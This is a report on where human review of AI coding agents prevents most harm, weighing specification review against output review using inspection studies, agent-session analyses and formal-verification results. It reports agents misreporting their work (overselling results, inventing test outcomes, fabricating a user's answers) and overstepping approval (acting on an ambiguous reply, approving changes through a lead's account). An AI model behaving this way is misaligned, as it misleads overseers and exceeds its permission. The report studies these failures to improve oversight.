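| August 2026 study of 8,600 sessions | Sessions with severe overselling | 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions |

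In more than a quarter of the misreporting episodes that Tang and colleagues found, the agent had also violated an explicit constraint, for example by reporting that it had met a condition when it had not. The instruction, the work and the report can therefore all differ, and a developer who reads only the report will believe that the agent obeyed.

Yang and colleagues' rate is higher partly because they checked whole reports, whether or not anybody had complained, and counted minor mistakes. In a separate analysis of 339 misleading claims that agents later admitted to, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. Others were less serious, such as one agent's claim that a list had grown from 6 items to 14 when it had grown to 10.

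The August 2026 study looked for worse cases. A model collected each agent's statements about its work and compared them with the session's log. To count as overselling, a statement had to contradict the log or describe a check the agent never made. It also had to be likely to mislead a reasonable user, and the truth had to be easy to state. An agent could excuse a gap only by naming it, so "let me know if you hit issues" did not excuse tests it had never run.

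The model rated a case severe if it had serious consequences, such as untested code going live, or was flagrant, such as inventing test results. A second model then argued against the verdict before confirming it. The 1.8% probably misses some severe cases, because the researchers required strong evidence in the log and found misleading omissions hard to detect.

In one severe case, an agent was supposed to ask a user questions and record the answers for other agents to follow. Its question tool was broken and returned sixteen empty replies. The agent made up an answer each time and saved it as the user's decision. This was an execution error, but any agent that later followed the file would have received a faulty specification. If that agent then failed, an investigator might blame the specification without realising that another agent had invented part of it.

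The three studies of real sessions are not independent, since all of them draw at least partly on SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a model gave 87.5% of sessions a success rating of 50 or higher. Agents could still be making false claims often, because an agent can do most of a job well and exaggerate the rest. The ratings may also be too generous, since Yang and colleagues warn that a confident closing statement can sway model judges.

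An agent's report that it completed a step is weak evidence that the step succeeded. Zeng and colleagues found that 65% of all steps failed, as did 57% of the steps that the agent reported as complete without naming any shortcoming. Reports from the strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, were more informative, with corresponding failure rates of 43% and 26%. Most agents that failed hadn't run out of time, since only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the limit.

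### Is a weak test a specification error?

A specification includes acceptance criteria, so a test that the person supplies is part of it. If a wrong result passes because the test is too weak, one could say that the specification was at fault. Whether it counts as at fault under the counterfactual test depends on what else the person wrote.

If the person says only "make these tests pass", an agent that passes them has followed the specification, and any remaining fault is a specification error. If the person also stated the requirement in words, a perfect executor would have met it however weak the tests were, so the failure is an execution error that the tests didn't catch. Tests that the agent writes for itself are part of the specification only if the person adopts them, for instance by approving them before the work begins.

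Whether the failures in METR's four patches from 2025 are specification errors depends on what counts as the specification. If it were only the developers' tests, all four would be specification errors, because the patches passed those tests. But the agent's task was to resolve the issue in full, and the projects documented their standards publicly. If a perfect executor would have read and followed those standards, all four are execution errors.

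In Tang and colleagues' data, underspecified instructions caused 15% of the episodes, and 18% involved faulty code. If every episode with faulty code counted as a specification error because better acceptance tests would have caught it, the specification share would rise to at most 33%. That share would still exclude many episodes in which the agent broke a constraint or misread a request.

Among failures that pass their checks, however, the share counted as specification errors would rise to 100%, because some better test could have caught each one. In the invented example with good tests, all 55 remaining failures would count as specification errors, including the 10 in which the agent ignored a correct instruction. The claim that most failures begin in the specification would then be true by definition, and it would not show whether a person reading the specification could have prevented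 them.

It is more useful to record where an error began separately from why nobody caught it. The web layout program failed because the agent misread a correct standard, and the failure went unnoticed because only two of the visible tests covered that type of layout.

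## What people find when they review a specification

Even if most failures began in specifications, reviewing them would help only if reviewers noticed the mistakes, and in the experiments they missed most of them. A team of three found about a third of the faults in a requirements document, and people who read an agent's plan trusted flawed plans as often as correct ones.

### Inspecting a requirements document

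Software engineers review documents through a formal procedure called inspection. Several reviewers read the document separately, meet to combine what they have found, and give the list to the author. Martin and Tsai (1990), in *N-Fold Inspection*, tested whether it is worth having several teams do this independently. Ten teams, totaling forty software engineers, inspected the same requirements for a railway's computer system. Each team found only a small part of the faults that the teams found together, and their findings overlapped little.

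Nobody knew how many faults that document contained. For *An experimental study of fault detection in user requirements documents* (1992), Schneider, Tsai and Martin therefore put a known number of faults into a document and gave it to nine teams of three. The detection rate was again low, and some kinds of fault were harder to find than others. A single team found 35% of the faults, and all nine together found 78%.

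If every fault had been equally easy to find, and each team had an independent 35% chance of finding it, nine teams would have found

1 − (1 − 0.35)⁹ ≈ 98%

The actual figure was 20 points lower, so some faults must have been hard for everybody to find. More reviewers help, but 27 people still missed more than a fifth of the faults.

How reviewers read also affects how many faults they find. In *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections* (Porter, Votta and Basili, 1995), 48 graduate students inspected two requirements documents in teams of three. Some read without a fixed method, some used a checklist, and others used "scenarios", in which each reviewer follows a set procedure for finding one class of fault. One reviewer might look only for missing functions and another only for contradictions. Teams using scenarios found more faults than the others, and teams using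 checklists did no better than those without a method.

These results probably overstate how well people usually review an agent's specification. The participants knew their job was to find faults, and they had colleagues doing the same. A developer who wants the agent to get started has less reason to look for problems. But that developer may know the project much better than a student knows an unfamiliar document.

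### Errors that leave nothing to read

A reviewer has to compare a specification with something to see that it is wrong. The table shows the comparison needed for different kinds of error.

| Error | What the reviewer must compare the text with |
|---|---|
| Two statements conflict, or a criterion is too vague to test | The rest of the text |
| A statement about the existing code is false | The code |
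| The text settles a question in a way the person would reject | What the person wants |
| The text leaves out something the person wants | What the person wants, if anything reminds them of it |
| The text relies on a false belief about the surroundings | The surroundings, which the text may not mention |

A careful outside reader can find errors of the first kind. The last two kinds are much harder to find because the specification may not contain a wrong sentence, and some of the hazards behind documented incidents weren't written down anywhere.

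Experiments with planted faults can include omissions, but not of requirements that nobody has thought of. When experimenters delete a rule from a complete document, other passages may still hint at it. The 35% figure is therefore probably too high as an estimate of the share of all specification errors a team would find.

Asking the person questions may be a better way to find omissions than reading the specification. Abdo and Brom's workflow with Claude Code starts with an interview in which the agent asks the user one question per message and records each decision, along with the consequences and the alternatives the user rejected. An interview can still miss what neither the user nor the agent thinks of, but asking "What happens to the customers whose accounts we delete?" could have reminded the manager of the warning email.

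### Can people tell when a specification is good enough?

A reviewer who approves a specification has to judge that everything it permits would be acceptable. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested how well people make this judgement. Its 62 participants were shown rules for a team of robots playing capture the flag on a grid, written in signal temporal logic, a formal notation for statements about what must happen and when, such as "reach the flag within 20 seconds and never touch an opponent".

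Each participant judged in 30 cases whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win the game. They could answer that the rules were valid, that no plan could satisfy them, or that the rules allowed a plan that might lose.

Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. When the rules permitted a losing plan, participants were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. Someone reviewing an agent's specification could easily do the same, by picturing the agent doing something sensible and not asking what else the text allows.

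Translating the symbols into English didn't make participants more accurate, although they preferred the English versions. People who knew formal methods tended to score higher, but the 13 most familiar with them were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Length can't explain these results, since the longest specification had only 49 symbols.

The task was new to everyone, and a mistake cost participants only a small bonus. A developer reviewing rules for a familiar product could well do better. But when Siu and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study of people trained in a similar logic, they found signs of the same tendency to approve, though those participants were more accurate overall.

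### Approving an agent's plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied plans written in ordinary language. An agent running on GPT-3.5-turbo wrote plans for six errands, and 248 people recruited online worked with it in a simulation. Half of them could edit the plans, and a separately chosen half could approve or correct each action as the agent carried it out. Before the agent carried out a plan, participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

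Three of the six original plans were flawed. The table shows how many participants trusted each plan when they could not edit it. These figures are calculated from the study's averages. The last column shows how often the result was correct when users had no part in either stage.

| Errand | Original plan | Trusted it | Correct result without user involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | Flawed | 84% | 0% |
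| Paying a credit card bill | Flawed | 84% | 78% |
| Booking a television repair | Flawed | 94% | 44% |
| Setting an alarm | Correct | 95% | 95% |
| Booking flights | Correct | 86% | 98% |
| Planning a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

Participants trusted 87% of the flawed plans and 87% of the correct ones, so their approval revealed nothing about whether a plan was flawed.

Trusting a flawed plan was sometimes reasonable, since the credit card plan usually led to the right result anyway. The currency plan never did, because it put both exchanges in one step. The agent could carry out only one action per step, so it skipped one exchange. Most participants trusted this plan even though a tutorial had explained the one-action rule.

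The plan for the trip to Japan was correct, but when the agent carried it out, it tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Nobody could have found the cause of this failure by reviewing the plan. Letting users check each action raised the share of correct results from 6% to 23%.

Editing the plan did little to help. It raised the share of correct currency exchanges from zero to between 10% and 13%, but it also damaged plans that had been fine. Among participants who couldn't correct the agent's actions, editing lowered the share of correct alarms from 95% to 75%. Overall, the share of correct results was highest when users were involved in both planning and execution, but at 56% it wasn't significantly different from the 54% achieved with no user involvement.

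These people were doing tasks that weren't their own, with a bonus of £0.05 for each good plan or correct result. Someone spending their own money would probably read more carefully. The agent's model is also old. Newer models make fewer obvious mistakes, but review might not be any easier, because the remaining flaws would be harder to spot.

An agent may also misread an approval. In one of Abdo and Brom's projects, the agent asked whether to keep or replace a chapter's figures, and took the authors' ambiguous reply as consent to replace them. An AI reviewer warned that nobody had approved the new tasks, but the agent edited them and started work within two minutes without asking again. The authors later had the change reversed. Abdo and Brom also cite a study of a financial technology start-up in which the only approval for 71 of 263 code changes came from an agent using the technical lead's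 account.

### How developers review specifications

*Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of what developers do. It draws on interviews with 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built tools for spec-driven development, and on an analysis of online discussions and 266 active public repositories.

Agents drafted most of the specifications. Most of the interviewees who used the method but hadn't built a tool read the specifications only in part or had other agents review them. Those who read every specification in full typically worked in organisations where product managers and senior engineers reviewed them together. In the repositories, 98.3% of specification files had a single recorded author, and bots wrote 68.5% of the comments on specific lines. Colleagues may have discussed the files elsewhere, so these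 figures don't prove that nobody read them.

Much work also has no specification to review. Most practitioners used the method mainly for large new features and skipped it for small tasks and bugs. One interviewee said there was no time for it when production needed an urgent repair. Another warned that even a small change might affect ten other features.

Students used specifications even more loosely. In *Is This Code Mine?*, 18 pairs of students had to write a specification before each part of their application. Agents wrote 69% of the 277 specifications, sometimes from a prompt of a few words. One in seven was committed together with the code it described, so there is no recorded point at which anyone could have reviewed the specification before the code was written. One team rewrote its project's history to make its specifications look older. The students had a week and a target of 100,000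 lines of code, which gave them little reason to read anything carefully.

Most of the people Agarwal and colleagues interviewed thought that specifications made agents more reliable, but they couldn't separate this effect from improvements in the models. One team quoted from the online discussions had compared using specifications with direct prompting. The team reported that specifications took two to three times as many tokens and about twice as long, and said it "couldn't prove it improved the code".

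### When a reviewed specification goes out of date

A specification can also be right when a reviewer approves it and become wrong later. Agarwal and colleagues call this spec decay, and distinguish it from an agent departing from the specification as it writes the code. Suppose a specification requires logins to expire after 30 minutes. If the agent implements 60, it has made an execution error. But suppose the agent implements 30, and the team later changes the limit to 60 in the code without updating the specification. If an agent then restores the 30-minute limit, that is a specification error, like following an outdated context file. The reviewer still did nothing wrong, because the specification was right at the time.

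Detailed specifications are likely to go out of date sooner. In a sample of documents from the repositories, a model classified 77.6% as describing both what the software should do and how to build it. Three-quarters of those named details such as functions, file paths or library versions, which can change while the intended behaviour stays the same.

It is unclear how common decay is. Most specification files (81.5%) have only one recorded commit, but Agarwal and colleagues warn that commit counts can't show decay. A file loses its earlier history in this data when someone moves it, and one popular tool moves every record of a completed change. Some files are also meant only as records of past changes, so nobody needs to update them.

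Interviewees mostly compared specifications with code when they finished a change. Some had built their own checks to catch later mismatches, using scheduled agent reviews or automatic tests. These were expensive, and one toolmaker's checking command worked only about half the time. Even a reliable check would show only that the code and the specification differ, so a person would still have to decide which is right.

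### What AI reviewers find

An AI reviewer might read specifications closely when people don't. Abdo and Brom analysed nine pieces of work in seven of their own projects, including software, books and the paper itself. At each stage, a separate AI reviewer checked the latest document against a fixed list of defects. It labelled a finding "blocking" if the main agent had to fix it before handing the document to the user.

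The first review reported a blocking defect in 15 of 20 documents, including all four specifications. Across all 37 reviews of specifications, the reviewer never gave a clean report. Its most common blocking complaints about them were:

- a technical claim without evidence (15 citations)
- an acceptance criterion that depends on opinion (11)
- a decision by the user that the specification doesn't cover (8)
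- a specification that makes a decision of its own (6)

A reviewer can find all of these by reading the specification alongside the list and the project's other documents. The third is the closest to an omission, and the reviewer could find it only because an earlier document recorded the user's decision.

Repeating the review sometimes produced more findings. In three projects, the agent requested another review 30 times after a report with no blocking defect, and six of those reviews reported a blocking defect. Some of these defects may have been new, since the document had usually been revised between reviews. Nobody checked how many of the findings were real. The reviewer was instructed to expect a clean report most of the time, but only 5 of its 111 reports were clean, so it may have raised many false alarms.

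Abenhaïm's refactoring, which involved about 85 corrections to the specification and 116 to the code, shows how long reviews can keep finding faults. The specification reviews led to 11, 7, 9 and 8 corrections in rounds 10 to 13, then none in round 14. The code reviews led to only 2 corrections in round 5 but 13 in round 8. One round with few or no corrections is therefore weak evidence that few faults remain. Abenhaïm required two consecutive rounds without findings before accepting the code, but only one for the specification.

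The specification reviews also covered only some kinds of error. In each of the fourteen rounds, the agent compared the text with the existing program, and the list of affected files grew from 110 to 160 as it discovered dependencies it had missed. An agent is well suited to this work because the facts are in the code. But none of the rounds could test whether the text described what Abenhaïm wanted. After release, Abenhaïm revised one decision about the interface. That may have been a change of mind or a preference missing from the specification, but it hadn't come up in the reviews.

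The 85 and 116 corrections can't be read as shares of specification and execution errors. One correction to the text may have prevented several mistakes in the code, and the 116 don't include compiler and test failures, which the agent corrected separately.

### The best case for reviewing specifications

Despite these results, reading a specification has advantages over reading code. The specification is usually much shorter. In Agarwal and colleagues' repositories, the median specification was 673 words long, which takes about three minutes to read. Even Abenhaïm's 55-page specification was far shorter than the change it described, which added 23,663 lines and removed 11,850.

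Reviewing a specification can also reveal decisions that would be hard to notice in code. Some of Agarwal and colleagues' interviewees found that reading an agent's draft showed them how the agent had understood their request and what they themselves hadn't yet decided. One read each draft asking "is that what I want?" The review can help even if the reader doesn't find every fault, because catching one wrong decision early could save a day of work on the wrong product.

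Correcting a specification before the agent acts can prevent irreversible damage. Engineers have long argued that correcting errors early also takes less work. One study at Shell estimated that each hour spent inspecting requirements saved 30 hours of maintenance. In *A Review of Software Inspections*, Porter, Siy and Votta (1995) are sceptical of such estimates because the calculations assume that every fault missed by inspection would reach customers, when testing would have caught some of them. Inspections also cause delays. The review estimates that they lengthened one release of AT&T's telephone switching software from 60 weeks to 70.

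Agents can rewrite code in minutes, which further weakens the argument about cost. The argument about damage is still strong when an agent can delete data or send money.

### When the agent writes the draft

Agent-written drafts make some omissions easier to find. If the agent's draft for deleting the inactive accounts says "delete the accounts immediately, without notifying the owners", the manager can notice that the warning email is missing and reject the instruction. A draft that only describes the database query wouldn't remind the manager of the email.

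But a draft can also make a guess look like a decision. The person may never have considered whether to notify the owners, yet a well-organised document now presents the question as settled. Participants in the study by He and colleagues were similarly shown a plausible plan, and they usually trusted it. Long drafts make this worse, and several of Agarwal and colleagues' interviewees complained that agents' specifications were hard to read.

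Agarwal and colleagues also point out that when one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, a single misunderstanding can spread to all three. The person reading the specification may then be the only independent check. If that person skims it or asks another agent to approve it, nobody has compared the agent's understanding with what the person wanted.

Some changes could make reviews more effective. Agarwal and colleagues recommend that people write or approve the acceptance criteria themselves, even if agents produce the rest. Siu and colleagues suggest showing reviewers several specifications and asking which one is valid, so that they can't simply say yes. They also suggest showing examples of what the agent would do under each one. Porter and colleagues describe an older technique, in which reviewers get questions they can answer only by studying the document closely.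 For the inactive accounts, one question might be "What will a customer who left last year receive before we delete their data?" A manager who has to answer "nothing" is more likely to remember the email.

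## Where a given amount of review prevents the most harm

A team with an hour for review can spend it on the specification or on what the agent did. The better choice depends on how many failures begin in each, what fraction of them reviewers would catch, how much harm they do and how long the review takes. A team that knows only the share of failures that begin in the specification can't tell which choice is better.

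### When 60% isn't enough

Let p be the share of failures that begin in the specification, d_s the fraction of those that specification review catches, and d_e the fraction of execution errors that output review catches. If the two reviews cost the same and all failures do the same harm, specification review prevents more failures only if

p × d_s > (1 − p) × d_e

Suppose that 60 of 100 failures begin in the specification and 40 in execution. If specification review catches 30% of the specification errors, slightly less than a team of three caught when reviewing a requirements document, it prevents 18 failures. If output review catches 80% of the execution errors, it prevents 32. At these detection rates, specification review would prevent more failures only if specification errors caused more than about 73% of them.

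The 80% is an assumption and may be too high. *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (Boehm and Basili, 2001) reports that peer reviews of software catch 31% to 93% of defects, with a median of about 60%. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone. In the example, output review no longer prevents the most harm if it catches less than 45% of the execution errors.

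Harm and cost can also reverse the result. If h_s and h_e are the average harm of each kind of failure, and c_s and c_e the cost of each review, the comparison becomes

p × d_s × h_s / c_s > (1 − p) × d_e × h_e / c_e

If specification failures do twice as much harm as execution failures, the 18 failures that specification review prevents would have done more harm than the 32 that checking output prevents. If reading a specification takes a quarter as long as checking the output, a team can cover four times as many tasks in the same time and prevent 72 failures instead of 32. The time saved is a strong argument for reading specifications, but only until the team has read them all.

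Average harm is hard to estimate because a few failures can cause most of the harm. Boehm and Basili cite an analysis of nine large IBM products in which about 0.3% of the defects caused about 90% of the downtime. A review could catch most failures and still prevent little harm if it missed the few most harmful ones.

### Dividing the hours

A team can use more than one kind of review. Suppose each review in the example takes an hour, and each further hour catches the same fraction of the failures that remain.

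| Hour | Failures prevented by specification review | Failures prevented by output review |
|---|---|---|
| First | 18.0 | 32.0 |
| Second | 12.6 | 6.4 |
| Third | 8.8 | 1.3 |
| Fourth | 6.2 | 0.3 |

A team with four hours should spend one on output and three on the specification, which prevents 71 failures. Four hours of output review would prevent 40, and four hours of specification review 46. In general, the best division is the one at which the last hour spent on each kind of review prevents the same amount of harm. (With whole hours, this can only be approximate.)

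The table is probably too optimistic about repeating a review. In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) prove that repetition has diminishing returns whenever some faults are harder to find than others. Let θ be the chance that a method misses a given fault. Two independent uses of the method miss an average fault with probability

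E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E is the average over all faults and Var is the variance. The variance is zero only if every fault is equally hard to find. Otherwise, the faults that survive the first review tend to be the hard ones, so the second review finds fewer.

For two different methods, A and B, the covariance replaces the variance:

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is negative if the faults that are hard for one method to find tend to be easy for the other. Suppose a method finds 90% of one half of the faults and 10% of the other half. It finds 50% overall, and using it twice finds 59%. Combining it with a method with the opposite strengths finds 91%.

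Specification review and output review may complement each other. In *What do we know about defect detection methods*, Runeson, Andersson and colleagues (2006) compared 12 studies, with somewhat inconclusive results. They recommend inspecting requirements and designs, and testing code, and they note that different methods find different defects.

Some agent software already reviews work both before and after acting. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes an agent that must look for ambiguities before it carries out a plan and ask the user about any unresolved choice that matters. The agent also reviews its results before reporting them in certain cases, such as when it has carried out a plan or made ten tool calls.

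### The same share with different numbers of failures

Suppose a better model reduces execution failures from 40 to 4, while specification failures stay at 60. Specification failures rise from 60% to 94% of the total, although the specifications are no worse. The share would also be 94% if execution failures stayed at 40 and specification failures rose to 600.

| | Specification failures | Execution failures | Specification share | Prevented by specification review | Prevented by output review |
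|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 40 | 60% | 18 | 32 |
| Better agent | 60 | 4 | 94% | 18 | 3.2 |
| Worse specifications | 600 | 40 | 94% | 180 | 32 |

With the better agent, the team should spend its hour reviewing the specification, because reviewing output would catch few errors. But specification review prevents only as many failures as it did before, while with the worse specifications it prevents ten times as many. A team that knows only that specification errors cause 94% of failures can't tell whether to spend less time on review overall or much more.

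The same caution applies to the coding sessions in which violated constraints grew as a share of developers' objections while objections became rarer.

### What remains after a proof

Formal verification comes closest to eliminating execution errors. Developers write a precise specification and a mathematical proof that the program satisfies it, and a computer checks every step of the proof. One might expect nearly all the remaining failures to come from errors in the specification.

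Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, tested this on IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of data on several servers. They spent more than eight months reading code and running tests, and found 16 bugs:

- 11 in the shim layer, the unproved code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk
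- 3 in the verification tools
- 2 in the specifications

The study found no bugs in the proved protocols, the rules by which the servers coordinate. A year of bug reports from four unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs. Those systems are larger and have many more users, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the proofs seem to have prevented a kind of error that persists in mature software. In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a mailing-list post about the study, Derek Jones (2017) objects that a fair comparison would be with other techniques given the same resources.

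Only 2 of the 16 bugs (13%) were in specifications, but the share rises to 81% if all the bugs in the shim layer also count as specification errors. The proofs relied on false assumptions about this layer. For example, Verdi's shim code expected a single read from the network to return a client's whole request, and the server crashed when only part of the request had arrived. One can classify this as a specification error, because the proof assumed something false about the proved code's environment, or as an implementation error, because the developers wrote faulty shim code.

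Neither of the two specification bugs made a server misbehave. IronFleet's specification didn't require the server to carry out each request exactly once, although the server did. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of code so that the server no longer did this, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers said they had known about the omission and didn't consider it a bug.

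Testing was still useful after the proofs, since the researchers' test kit can detect 13 of the 16 bugs. A more recent example is *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, an April 2026 post on kirancodes.me about a verified version of the compression library zlib. In 105 million runs, the tests found no memory errors in the application code, but they did find two bugs outside the proofs. One came from a missing specification, and the other was in the software that runs programs written in Lean, the language of the proof.

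The proof checker can also be wrong. According to Openwall (2026), someone published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a claim about whole numbers, in July 2026. Lean accepted the false proof because of a bug in its core, and a second, independent checker accepted it too.

### Errors that happen after the review

Reviewing a specification can't catch an agent's later departures from it. In the original example, even a perfect specification review would not prevent the 40 execution failures.

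Output review can catch both kinds of error if the reviewer compares the result with what the person wanted. Suppose it catches 80% of the 40 execution failures and 20% of the 60 specification failures. It prevents 32 + 12 = 44 failures, and specification review would have to catch about 73% of specification failures to prevent as many.

This advantage disappears if the reviewer or an automatic test compares the result only with the specification, and it shrinks if the reviewer shares the false belief behind the specification.

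### Does late correction cost more?

If reviewers don't catch a specification error until they see the output, somebody has to redo the work. Boehm and Basili write that correcting a problem after delivery often costs 100 times as much as correcting it during requirements and design, though the ratio is closer to five for small, noncritical systems.

Nearly every citation for the claim that issues are harder to resolve later leads back to Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* or related work, according to *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016). The book's cost curve uses data from large projects at four companies in the 1970s, and the original studies didn't publish their individual data points. In one later table of nine supposed studies, only Boehm's book used real project data.

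Menzies and colleagues then examined 171 projects from 2006 to 2014 whose developers logged their time in minutes. The table shows how long it took to find and fix errors introduced in the requirements. In each row, the slowest 10% of fixes took longer than the time in the last column.

| Stage at which developers removed the error | Median minutes | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements review | 13 | 42 |
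| Design inspection | 9 | 38 |
| Code inspection | 13 | 45 |
| Unit test (of one component) | 10 | 40 |
| Integration test (of components together) | 33 | 95 |
| System test | 24 | 126 |

The differences in this table aren't statistically significant. Across all the data, the only significant rise in fix time was for errors introduced during planning, from a median of 8 minutes in a requirements review to 24 in a unit test.

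These results don't rule out a steep rise after delivery, because the data end before then. But Boehm's curve for large projects had already risen about a hundredfold by that point, and these projects show no similar rise. They were mostly small, with a median team of six and a median length of two months, and all used a process that emphasises early review, so large projects may still fit Boehm's curve.

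Abenhaïm argues that, for agents, an error caught in the specification takes a paragraph to fix, while the same error in the code requires a set of connected changes. His figures don't show a large difference in time. The fourteen rounds on the specification averaged 35 minutes, or about 6 minutes per correction. The range he reports for the rounds on the code implies 3 to 14 minutes per correction. However, the two sets of rounds corrected different errors, and correcting the specification first may have kept harder ones out of the code.

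Agents can also repair some finished code cheaply. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) tested agents on proposed code changes that broke a project's rules. Giving the agents feedback from an automatic checker raised the average cost per change from $0.06 to $0.17 with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from $0.91 to $1.73 with Claude Fable 5.1. These figures exclude people's time, but they suggest that the cost of late correction is a weak reason to prefer specification review for ordinary, unreleased code.

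### Actions that nobody can undo

Once an agent has deleted the only copy of a file or sent a confidential email, it may be impossible to undo the harm. In that case, reviewing the output can only reveal the loss. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes the same point about asking for approval too late, which it calls "notification rather than control".

In the original example, output review caught 32 execution failures and specification review caught 18 specification failures. If output review happens after the agent has acted, and people can undo only half of the execution failures it catches, it prevents the harm from 16. Specification review is then the better choice, provided that it catches the errors before they do any harm.

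A third option is to review each irreversible action just before the agent takes it. This is still output review, and it can catch execution errors that arose after somebody approved the specification. Warnings also worked best at this point in the replicated incidents.

But a reviewer who is good at explaining failures may be bad at preventing them. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested AI supervisors in a simulated back office for an online shop. A supervisor saw each irreversible action, such as a refund, cancellation or email, before it happened, and could replace one action per run. It didn't know whether the run would otherwise fail. The researchers then compared the results when the agent continued from the replacement with the results when it continued from its original action.

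OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at finding a useful correction when given a whole run and told that it had failed. As a live supervisor, it was the weakest of five, scoring 14.5 points lower on the same runs. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open model, was one of the two best live supervisors. A team should test a supervisor on live decisions, since its explanations of past failures may be a poor guide to how well it supervises.

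### When to move review to the specification

The case for moving human review to the specification is strongest when automatic checks already catch most execution errors, because reviewing execution then prevents only failures that those checks miss. If tests stop 36 of the 40 execution failures, a reviewer who catches 80% of the rest prevents about three, while the same time spent on the specification prevents 18.

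The checks need a standard that the agent didn't invent, such as the executable scenarios that Zietsman proposes, and the agent must not be able to skip or change them. Abdo and Brom distinguish three ways of controlling an agent: instructions that it may ignore, a strong specification followed by a build that people trust, and controls that it can't edit. Without the third kind, a team that stops reviewing output is relying on trust.

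Specification review is also more useful when the reviewers know the agent's surroundings and what the person wants. Boehm and Basili observe that the requirements for interactive systems often emerge from prototypes. When they do, an hour of trying a rough version may prevent more harm than an hour of reading its specification.

The work should also be reversible, or an independent check should come before each irreversible step. The company could disable the inactive accounts for thirty days before deleting anything. Salons that still used the calendar would complain in time to get their data back.

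Finally, the team should keep reviewing a random sample of outputs, because a new model or a new kind of task could make execution errors more common. If a careful reviewer finds no execution errors in 60 randomly chosen results, the team can be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, it would need about 3,000 results without an error. Sampling is therefore a poor defence against rare disasters, and restricting what the agent can delete or send is more practical.
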